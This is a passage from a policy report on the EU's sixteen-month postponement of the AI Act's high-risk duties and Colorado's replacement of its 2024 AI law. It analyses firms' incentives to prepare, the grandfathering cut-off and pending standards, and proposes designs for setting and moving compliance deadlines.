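A firm that expected the duties to survive and doubted only the date faced the milder risk in the worked example. Building early costs 10, plus about 1.33 in running costs if the date moves by sixteen months. Waiting costs 12.73 if the old date holds and 8.81 if it moves. Building early is cheaper only if the old date has more than about a 48% chance of holding. Few firms can have put the chance that high after March 2026, when the Parliament's committees had backed the delay by 101 votes to 9. The old date could then hold only if the legislators ran out of time. They nearly did, but pausing preparations that spring would still have been a reasonable bet.

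### Whether the delay was justified

In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission justified the later dates by citing missing guidance and a lack of bodies to assess products, in addition to the late standards and national authorities. It warned that these gaps would raise costs and slow innovation. Niestadt reports the Commission's estimate that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

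A postponement saves a firm money only on work it hasn't done yet or can stop doing. The estimate therefore implies that firms would do less compliance work during the delay than under the old dates. The D.C. Circuit had made a similar point about American chemical plants. The Commission nevertheless expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because it was not changing the main requirements or the systems they cover. That is hard to accept for the delay itself, because a job applicant screened in early 2027 with a system launched that January has less protection than under the original schedule.

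The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It called the amendments technical and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. Yet it had proposed to tie the dates to the availability of standards, and the Council and the Parliament chose fixed dates instead, so at least one alternative existed. Niestadt points out that the EU's own guidelines call for an assessment when the Commission has such a choice.

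Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, argued in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the Act can legally apply without the standards, since firms may show compliance in other ways. She considered member states' delays in appointing national enforcement authorities an even bigger problem, because the Act can't work without those authorities. This matters for incentives too, because firms could do little about a government that had not appointed its authority, and preparing without standards did not make the deadline more likely to hold.

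Firms may have had more influence over the standards, because businesses sit on the committee that writes them, alongside researchers, consumer groups and others. A company that wanted a later deadline had some reason to let the discussions drag on. There is no evidence here that any company did so, and the difficulty of the work could explain the delay. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Greater openness would make it easier to check who slowed the work and why.

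Large industry groups supported the delay, and European telecoms companies wanted a longer one. In the Commission's consultation, smaller firms asked for tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. Consumer and civil-society groups opposed the delay, and *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) reported regret among experts and members of the Parliament as well. Campaigners also complained about access to the Commission. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reported that two campaign groups had counted the Commission's meetings in 2025 and found that 69% were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. Business groups' greater access may help explain why the Commission proposed the delay, but the standards would have been late anyway.

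The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of firms, raised a different objection. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argued that extra time doesn't solve the real problems. The same standards are supposed to cover fields as different as healthcare and policing, and few assessment bodies are qualified under all the laws that can apply to one product. A firm that couldn't comply because a standard was missing might still not have it by the new deadline.

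So far she is partly right. The standard on quality management came out in October 2026, about two months after the old date but more than a year before the new one. The delay therefore gave firms time with that standard that they would not have had. But the four other main standards the committee had listed, including the one on risk management, were still unfinished in October. The quality management draft took roughly a year from the start of public consultation to publication. At that pace, any draft that enters consultation after the end of 2026 will miss the December 2027 deadline.

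### How a later cut-off exempts more systems

The Act's grandfathering rule exempts most existing systems from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. When the EU postponed the duties, it also moved the cut-off for this exemption, so some products will be exempt for much longer than the sixteen-month delay. A hiring system first sold in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old dates, but its vendor can now keep selling it after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk duties.

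Suppose vendors launch ten new types of high-risk system a month, and each year a fifth of the exempt types change significantly or leave the market. Delaying the cut-off by sixteen months would exempt 160 more types. Five years after the new cut-off, about 52 of those would still be on sale and exempt. These numbers are invented, but the effect would last for years at any plausible rate of change or withdrawal.

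The exemption is also more generous than the one for American trucks. A haulage company that wanted to avoid the 2007 engines had to buy every extra truck before the standard began, and manufacturers could build only a limited number. Under the European Union's one-unit rule, an AI vendor can get the exemption with a single early customer and look for the rest afterwards.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that this gives companies a reason to launch early, especially the riskiest systems, which have the most obligations. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory also thought companies might race to market before late 2027. Both men made these predictions in April 2026, before the regulation passed, and neither offered evidence that a company had changed its plans. If vendors behave like truck buyers, most of the rush will come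 in the last months before the cut-off.

The rapid development of AI should limit the benefit of the exemption, because a vendor that wants to keep it has to leave the basic design alone while competitors improve theirs. That is easier for a simple program that ranks loan applicants than for a product whose vendor wants to replace the underlying model every year. But the same rule could discourage safety improvements. A vendor that finds that its hiring software treats older applicants unfairly may hesitate to rebuild it if doing so would bring the whole product under the Act. The Commission has promised guidance on which modifications count as substantial.

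For another duty, the EU gave existing systems only a short extension. Companies must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that computers can detect them. Systems already on sale before 2 August 2026 received four extra months to comply, until 2 December 2026, so companies could not gain a lasting exemption by launching early.

### Other changes for firms that had prepared

The regulation that moved the August 2026 deadline back by sixteen months also changed some of the duties firms had been preparing for. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that software used only for convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would endanger people or property. Some product makers may therefore have prepared for duties that no longer apply to them. Small and medium-sized companies can now use a simplified quality management system, which the Act had reserved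 for the smallest firms. A company of 100 people that had already built the full system had spent more than it needed to.

The EU also weakened a duty that was already in force. Since February 2025, firms had had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. The Commission had wanted to remove the obligation on firms entirely, which it expected to save them €222.75 million a year, more than its highest estimate of the savings from the later dates. Firms that complied did not lose everything they had spent, because training has some value without a rule, but they learned that a rule can still change after they have met its deadline.

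Several details are still to come, and the Commission has its own deadlines for supplying them.

| Date | What is due | Firms most affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law | Makers of regulated products |
| 2 August 2027 | Decision on which AI duties to limit where product law protects people equally well | Makers of regulated products |
| 2 September 2027 | Guidance and a template for monitoring systems after sale | All high-risk providers |
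| 2 December 2027 | Annex III duties begin | Providers of hiring, credit and similar systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Annex I duties begin; separate AI rules for machinery apply | Makers of regulated products and machinery |

Source: European Union.

A maker of AI medical devices therefore has a good reason to leave some of its work until August 2027, when it should learn which duties remain and would still have a year to finish. A hiring-software company will have only three months between the monitoring guidance and its deadline. If the Commission is late again, the company will be in much the same position as in 2026, and other firms will notice. The legislators seem to have anticipated this risk, since the regulation calls on the Commission to have its support measures ready in time to avoid further delays.

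### Colorado's delay and repeal

Colorado's legislature tried to amend its 2024 AI act over two years and three sessions, according to Ballard Spahr. In 2025, Governor Jared Polis called a special session partly to reduce the act's economic cost. Duball reports in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* that legislators failed to agree on new content and instead moved the starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

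Colorado's legislators wanted this delay so that they would have time to change the duties, which gave firms there reason to worry about repeal. In the worked example, a firm that fears repeal and whose work would have no other use should build only if it is at least 79% sure of enforcement. The threshold is 48% for a firm that fears only a sixteen-month delay.

Enforcement became even less likely in spring 2026. The developer xAI sued to block the act, and the US Justice Department joined the case. On 27 April a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing it (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Lowenstein Sandler reports that the state's attorney general confirmed he would not enforce the old law that summer while the new one was pending. The legislature passed the replacement on 9 May, and Polis signed it five days later, 47 days before the 2024 act would have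 taken effect. Even Robert Rodriguez, who wrote the original act, told CBS News that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*).

The worked example roughly estimates what this cost firms that had prepared. A company that spent 10 on work for Colorado alone, and gained 2 from fewer product failures, lost 8. If it could reuse part of the work elsewhere, at a value of 4, it lost 4. A company that had waited lost nothing. In the EU, an early firm lost about 2.5 from the sixteen-month postponement, before counting any private benefit, and still had a system it would need in 2027.

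Some of the work firms did for Colorado's 2024 law also remained useful within the state. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the new law as focused on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. Developers must explain the intended and harmful uses of their systems, the kinds of training data, and how customers should oversee the systems. A firm that had already listed its automated tools and recorded what each one does can use those records. The new law does not require the risk-management programme or the impact assessments, which were probably the more expensive part of the work.

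It is much harder to say how many firms lost money in this way. Duball quotes a lawyer, the bill's sponsor and the head of a technology trade group, but none of them says what firms had spent. The trade group's head praised the replacement as more workable for start-ups, small businesses and employers. A company that had finished its risk programme might have disagreed, since its competitors no longer had to pay for one.

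Firms now face similar doubts about the replacement law. The attorney general's detailed rules should define when a tool "materially influences" a decision, and therefore how many tools the law covers, but they may not be ready until the day the law takes effect. A company whose software only sorts applications for a human reader may not know until then whether it has to comply. Having seen one Colorado law replaced shortly before its deadline, the company has little reason to spend much before the rules are final.

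### What firms are known to have done

Law firms told their clients to keep preparing. Steptoe advised in July 2026 that the extra time should not slow them down, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned against treating the amendment as a broad pause. These warnings aren't evidence that clients kept preparing. Law firms have a financial reason to give this advice because they earn money from compliance work, and the warnings suggest they thought some clients might stop.

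Reports that firms welcomed a delay are no better as evidence of how it affected their investment in safety. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that in June banks welcomed the delay. A bank may welcome a delay because it has done nothing to prepare, or because it is nearly ready and wants to test its systems properly.

In June and July 2026, the compliance company Ethisphere surveyed 134 organisations, most of them large and multinational, about how their ethics and compliance teams use AI. Some of these uses, such as monitoring employees or recommending discipline, may fall under the high-risk rules for employment.

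| Practice | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Have a written AI policy | 85% |
| Keep a list of approved tools | 78% |
| Monitor or audit the use of AI tools | 32% |
| Require labels on AI-generated content | 21% |
| Require documentation of AI-assisted work | 15% |
| Measure AI's impact with defined metrics | 5% |

Source: Ethisphere.

Only 11% felt very prepared to answer questions from a regulator, auditor or board member about this use of AI, and almost a quarter felt unprepared. Most organisations had written the documents, which are cheap to produce, but far fewer had set up the monitoring and record-keeping that would show whether staff followed them. AI developers behaved similarly before their own deadlines. Meanwhile, 91% of respondents said their team had used more AI over the previous six months.

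None of this shows how the postponement affected companies' preparations. Ethisphere ran its survey after negotiators had agreed on the later date, and it gives no earlier results for comparison. Many of the teams might have been equally unprepared if the August deadline had held. Even with an earlier survey of the same size, a shift of less than about 11 percentage points in the share that monitor their tools could easily be due to chance, assuming two random samples of 134. Ethisphere also advises companies on compliance, so it has an interest in finding gaps, although its figures on written policies reflect well on the companies.

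Ethisphere's survey offers little evidence on whether regulatory uncertainty delayed safety work. Only 2% of respondents named such uncertainty as an obstacle to responsible AI adoption, while far more worried about wrong answers and leaks of confidential data. Ethisphere concluded that compliance teams were not waiting for the EU. But the question was about what held back the adoption of AI, and a team can adopt a tool quickly while putting off the records that an uncertain law would require.

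### Customers who still want evidence

Customers could keep vendors preparing even when regulators give them more time. Sharma, the founder of Move78 International, argued after the May agreement that buyers would still send vendors detailed questionnaires about their AI systems. A company that has to renew a contract or explain a purchase to its board cannot wait until December 2027 for the answers. In the worked example, such customers raise the vendor's private benefit from being ready. Sharma also saw a risk that some vendors would use the delay to postpone collecting evidence.

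The argument is plausible but incomplete, because the EU also postponed some of the reasons buyers had for asking for evidence. Companies that use high-risk systems must also meet certain duties, including human oversight and record-keeping, and these moved to the same later date. The exemption for systems that vendors launch before the cut-off generally also covers private companies that use them. A buyer that cares only about complying with the AI Act could therefore prefer an older system with less evidence behind it.

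Other buyers will keep asking about risk management because they fear a discrimination claim or a public scandal, neither of which depends on the Act's schedule. Public authorities have a further reason to ask, since the exemption for their systems ends in August 2030. A vendor that sells mainly to governments therefore gains less from rushing to launch than one that sells to private employers. To measure this pressure, researchers could compare buyers' questionnaires from before November 2025 with the same buyers' questionnaires from late 2026. If buyers dropped their questions about risk management or accepted weaker answers, the postponement probably reduced the private benefit of investing in safety as well as the legal pressure to do so.

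### Evidence that could still emerge

December 2026 is too early to judge the EU's postponement by its results. The new deadline is a year away, and outsiders can't yet tell whether a firm that has done nothing since July is sensibly waiting for the next standard or has given up on the work. The difference will become clearer in 2027, when firms that only deferred the work will have to start hiring and testing.

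The most promising comparison is within companies that had one AI deadline postponed and another left unchanged. For example, a bank that uses AI for credit scoring and also runs a customer chatbot had its high-risk duties for credit scoring postponed to December 2027, but still had to tell customers from August 2026 that they were talking to a machine. If the bank cut staff or spending on the credit system after November 2025 but kept up its work on the chatbot, the expected delay would be a likely cause, because a general shortage of money or specialists should have affected both projects. The chatbot duty is much easier to meet, so researchers would have to compare changes over time in each project rather than the amounts spent.

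Job adverts could provide similar evidence about firms that keep their budgets private. A fall in adverts for AI risk specialists after the Commission's proposal would be stronger evidence of the proposal's effect if it was steepest at companies selling Annex III systems and small at developers whose deadlines did not change. In Colorado, the equivalent comparison would be between firms that sold only in the state and firms that could reuse their compliance work for the EU.

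Researchers should collect budgets and project plans from 2025 and 2026 before firms discard them, because firms' later accounts may be unreliable. By 2028, firms that are ready will have an incentive to say they never stopped preparing, and firms that aren't could blame the changed deadline.

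## How to set and move deadlines for AI risk management

A legislature can start a duty on a calendar date or when an event occurs, such as the publication of a technical standard. The EU considered both for its high-risk AI duties. If the start depends on an event, anyone who can delay the event has some control over the deadline.

### Fixed dates and dates tied to an event

Under the Commission's proposal of November 2025, the duties would have begun six months after the Commission decided that firms had adequate support for complying for Annex III systems, and twelve months after that decision for Annex I systems. That support could consist of harmonised standards, Commission guidelines or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt itself. If the Commission made no decision in time, the duties would have begun on a backstop date.

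| Date of decision (examples) | Annex III duties begin | Annex I duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 | 1 April 2028 |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |
| No decision | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |

The adopted law turned the backstop dates into fixed dates. Under the Commission's version, the duties could have started earlier than those dates but not later, so CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* warned that businesses faced a "moving target".

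An early start was unlikely in practice. The European Commission's decision had to come before June 2027 to affect Annex III systems, but CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard for the central duty, went out for consultation only in May 2026. The quality management standard took about a year to go from consultation to publication, so this one might appear around May 2027. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard before citing it in the EU's Official Journal, and firms get the presumption of compliance only after that. The Commission could have acted sooner by relying on guidelines, since the trigger was its decision, not the availability of standards, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

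The Commission would therefore have controlled the start date, and could have delayed it until the backstop by doing nothing. Companies could have argued that its guidance was inadequate, and those on the standards committee could have raised more objections to the drafts. As with the American car makers, a firm's own lack of preparation would have been an argument for a later date, though the backstop limited how much time anyone could gain by stalling.

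An event-based start can also encourage early work, because a firm that needs a year to prepare can't safely wait for a decision that gives it only six months' notice. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) advised clients to keep working, partly because nobody knew when the decision would come. But firms could follow the progress of the standards, and most had good reason to expect the backstop date to apply.

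Businesses disagreed about whether to fix the dates or link them to standards and official guidance. According to Niestadt, the small-business group SMEunited wanted the link. Small firms without their own lawyers would be hurt most if a duty began before anyone had explained it. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates. In *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, another industry group, called the link "conceptually sound" but did not want key dates to depend on a Commission assessment. Parliament's committees chose fixed dates for "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, and the Council also favoured them.

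If a fixed date arrives and the standards are still missing, legislators face the same choice again. One way to avoid this is to keep the date for the duty and let only the means of proving compliance vary. The EU did this for general-purpose models in August 2025, when the duties took effect without harmonised standards and developers could use a code of practice instead. The European Parliament notes that the code does not give them a presumption of compliance. A large developer can tolerate uncertainty about whether it complies more easily than a small hiring-software company can.

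### Moving a date without casting doubt on the duty

DIGITALEUROPE wanted the EU to postpone the high-risk duties in a separate, fast-tracked law. The Commission had combined the delay with changes to the duties themselves, so legislators had to settle everything before August 2026. EU laws took about 20 months on average between 2019 and 2024, but legislators had little more than eight for this one. PwC warned in *EU’s Digital Omnibus offers AI regulatory relief, but questions remain* (2026) that if the amendment was late, it was unclear whether the old duties would become enforceable in the meantime.

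A separate law changing only the date would also have given firms a better incentive to prepare, because it would have suggested that the duties would survive. Firms prepare more readily when they think a duty may only be delayed than when they think it may be repealed. However, DIGITALEUROPE wanted to use the extra time to reconsider the duties, which would have left firms unsure which ones would remain, much as they were in Colorado. Separating the decision about the date from the decision about the duties therefore helps only if legislators then leave the duties alone, or at least name the parts they may still change.

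Legislators can also decide earlier whether to postpone a deadline. A law could require the regulator to publish a report a year before each deadline on whether the standards, authorities and assessors will be ready. In the EU, that report would have been due in August 2025, almost a year after the standards bodies admitted they were significantly late. Firms would have learned the new date before doing most of their compliance spending. An early report also gives opponents an earlier chance to lobby, but in the EU they lobbied anyway.

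A legislature can't stop its successors from changing a deadline, but it can limit how far an agency may move one. The limit should also cover temporary relief. Otherwise, the agency can keep the date and relax the requirement, as the Commission did with the bank trading rules.

### When a delay is justified

One good reason to delay AI duties is that nobody has agreed on how to test for compliance. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), which uses facial emotion recognition software as its example, notes that late standards leave organisations unsure which technical specifications they must meet. If a firm has to prove its system is accurate and there is no agreed test, it can choose a test that the system passes. Once the regulator has accepted that test, the firm has a reason to defend it against a better one, so an early rule can make a poor test hard to replace.

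Firms may also respond to an unclear duty by producing documents that don't reduce risk, as some safety staff already fear. Paperwork takes up a larger share of a small firm's budget than of a large one's. Niestadt reports that the Commission estimated companies' maximum compliance and administrative costs at €10,000 when it proposed the AI Act, but later said several of its cost estimates might be too low. Even two critics of the delay, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, accepted that some of the reasons for it might be "at least partially objective".

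The critics worried most about how the delay would affect fundamental rights while AI changes so quickly. In the fifteen months to August 2025, OpenAI alone released GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5. A vendor that rebuilds its hiring software around each major new model could sell several generations of it during a sixteen-month delay, each with faults that earlier tests were not designed to find. Standards take years to write, so if legislators wait for settled test methods, those methods may no longer suit the products.

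For some risks, the standards won't help much even when they are finished. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that the delay helps providers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, "in form but not in substance". These providers still have to write their own internal specifications for risks that the standards do not cover, so they gain little from postponing that work until the standards are ready.

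The arguments for and against postponement mostly concern different parts of the same duty. Immature tests are a good reason to postpone compulsory test methods and pass marks, but not to postpone requirements that companies list the systems they sell, name a manager who can withdraw them, and record serious failures. The cost to small firms could justify a later date for those firms alone, much as REACH gave companies with smaller volumes more time. But job applicants screened with a small vendor's software would then wait longer for protection, and a vendor with few staff may still have many users.

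### Interim duties and public reports

Regulators can postpone a full duty but have an interim duty take effect on the original date. The 1973 interim limits for American cars show that this can keep an industry investing during a delay. Pingen reports in the legal journal eucrim that the data protection authorities suggested something similar for AI, asking legislators to consider keeping the original date for certain obligations, such as transparency. The European Union instead postponed the main high-risk requirements together, including those on risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.

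An interim duty costs firms less than it might seem to. Suppose the full system in the worked example costs €10 million, and the duty brings forward €3 million of that by sixteen months. Spending the €3 million early costs the firm €360,000 in today's money, and running this part of the system in the meantime costs another €400,000. The total is about €760,000, before subtracting any benefit to the firm. If the legislature later repeals the duty, the firm can also lose whatever part of the €3 million it can't use elsewhere.

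The more serious danger is that firms do the work twice, as European banks did while they reported under the new trading rules. Legislators can reduce this duplication by making the interim duty part of the final one, so that completed work still counts later. They should also give the interim duty an end date. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep it and postpone the rest, as happened with the American car limits.

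Public reports can add pressure from customers and investors. AI developers have no single figure comparable to a bank's capital ratio, but they could publish how many high-risk systems they sell, what share of those have a finished risk assessment, how many serious failures have occurred, and how many people work mainly on safety. The regulator could keep details of unrepaired faults confidential so that attackers can't use them.

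Firms could make the figures they report look better than they should, for instance by counting a one-page form as a risk assessment, so the regulator has to check some reports. If skipping an assessment saves a firm €20,000 and the regulator checks one report in ten, the penalty has to exceed €200,000 to make cheating unprofitable. That is a large sum for a small vendor, so it may be better to check more reports and set a lower penalty.

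Reports could also weaken the deadline. If they show that most firms are unprepared, opponents of the duty will use them to argue for another delay, and firms that want one may exaggerate how far behind they are. Each report should therefore explain the cause of each gap. A firm waiting for a standard or an assessor has a better claim to more time than one that has not started preparing.

### Making early work count

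Developers can't save up AI safety work the way power plants saved pollution permits. Regulators could instead guarantee that work based on a published draft standard will count toward compliance for a limited time, even if the final standard differs.

In the worked example, suppose an early firm expects to spend an extra 2 next year adapting its system to the final standard if the rule holds. When the system has no private benefit or other use, the firm should build early only if it is at least 92% sure of enforcement, up from 79% without the extra spending. A guarantee that the firm won't have to do this rework brings the threshold back to 79%. But the guarantee could also protect a bad method, so the regulator should let it expire after a year or two and exclude any fault the firm already knows about.

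Grandfathering rewards an early launch instead of early safety work. When legislators postpone a duty, they can leave the cut-off for the exemption at the old date. A hiring system launched in early 2027 would then have until December 2027 to comply, instead of gaining a lasting exemption. In the earlier illustration, this would remove all 160 extra exempt types. DIGITALEUROPE defended a broad exemption because some regulated products take years to develop and certify, and because companies distribute software through updates rather than as individual units. The long development time is a strong reason to exempt medical devices but a weak one for hiring software that a vendor can update in weeks.

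Legislators could also set a date when every system's exemption ends, as the EU did for systems intended for public authorities. Until then, vendors should be able to repair a safety fault without losing the exemption. Some would try to describe a commercial upgrade as a repair, so all vendors should have to record the fault and show that the change fixes it.

Early work is also less risky if it would remain useful under a different law. In January 2026, PwC, which sells compliance advice, recognised that the proposed delay might tempt companies to wait, but advised them to build a "regulation-agnostic" system with a single list of AI uses and one process linking approval, risk assessment, testing, monitoring and incident management. Legislators could write the first stage of a duty around such work. Later stages should go further, because a company can have a complete list of its AI systems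 and still know little about whether they are safe.

### Time for auditors and standards bodies

Audit firms also have to decide whether to invest ahead of a deadline that may move. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. An audit firm that hires and trains specialists in 2027 will recover the cost only if the requirement takes effect or developers buy audits voluntarily. If Illinois postponed the audits, some of those specialists would probably take other jobs, making the new deadline harder to meet. Developers could then cite the shortage of auditors as a reason for another delay.

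The state could make better use of a small number of auditors by spreading the audits over the year. Suppose eight developers each need a team of five auditors for four months. Auditing them all at the same time would require 40 auditors, but if each team carried out three audits a year, three teams, or 15 people, would be enough. These numbers are hypothetical, but with so few developers and auditors, scheduling could greatly affect how many auditors are needed.

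Illinois could also ask developers to sign a contract with an auditor by the middle of 2027. Auditors could then count on some income before they hire, and the state would learn about a shortage at least six months before the audit requirement begins. Trial audits in late 2027 would show which records are missing. However, developers would have to choose auditors before anyone has seen their work. An auditor with three clients may also hesitate to criticise one that provides a third of its income, even though the law forbids fees that depend on the result. Publishing the audit method and having a second auditor repeat a sample of the tests would reduce that risk, but would take up more of the time of specialists who are already scarce.

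The EU needs assessment bodies as well as skilled auditors. DIGITALEUROPE warned that bodies approved under product law were not necessarily equipped or willing to seek approval under the AI Act. It also reported that several national authorities did not expect to be able to enforce the Act fully before 2027. A schedule should give assessment bodies and national authorities their own deadlines, well before the firms' deadline, and state what happens if they miss them.

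If a standard is late, the Commission could issue a common specification as a fallback. It would have to write the specification without the standards committee's full agreement, so the text might contain more mistakes. Companies on the committee might also stall if they expected the Commission's version to be weaker. But a missing standard would no longer be enough to stop the duty from taking effect.

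### A schedule for a sixteen-month postponement

The EU's old and new deadlines for hiring software, 2 August 2026 and 2 December 2027, can illustrate how these choices fit together. The EU can no longer follow this schedule from the start, but another legislature could use it for a similar delay.

| Part of the duty | Binds on the old date | Reported every six months | Waits for standards |
|---|---|---|---|
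| Risk management | Named manager; list of systems and foreseeable harms | Share of systems with a finished assessment | Required method for rating risks |
| Data | Record of where training data came from | Share of systems tested for unequal results | Required measures of bias |
| Record-keeping | Log of decisions and serious failures | Number of serious failures | Detailed log format |
| Human oversight | A person who can overrule the system | Share of customers given instructions and training | Tests of whether oversight works |
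| Accuracy and security | Written reason for selling a system with a known serious fault | Test results and methods used | Compulsory tests and pass marks |

The parts that become binding in August 2026 need no new science, and a small company can do most of them with its existing staff. The company files its first report in February 2027 and its second in August 2027, stating whether each gap is due to a missing standard, a missing assessor or its own unfinished work. A system launched after August 2026 gets no lasting exemption.

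The standards bodies have until 2 December 2026 to finish the standards. If one is not ready by then, the Commission publishes a temporary specification based on the latest draft. The risk management draft had been out for consultation since May, so the Commission would have had a text to use. Firms then have twelve months to apply the temporary specification, the minimum DIGITALEUROPE said they need after the Commission cites a standard. Firms that follow the specification can rely on it until twelve months after the Commission cites the final standard.

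The full duty begins on 2 December 2027 whether or not the final standards exist. A firm that still can't comply may apply for one extension, but only for a gap it has already reported and did not cause. This resembles ECHA's extensions for missing chemical test data. The interim duties continue to apply.

When a firm caused the gap itself, the regulator could charge a fee small enough that officials would be willing to impose it. If the risk management system in the worked example costs €10 million, a firm that delays it by a year saves €0.91 million by spending the money later and €1 million in running costs. A yearly fee of about €1.9 million would cancel that advantage over a competitor that was ready on time. A rich developer might still pay the fee to keep a profitable product on sale. The fee should therefore rise quickly after the first few months, and the regulator should still be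 able to order a dangerous AI system off the market.
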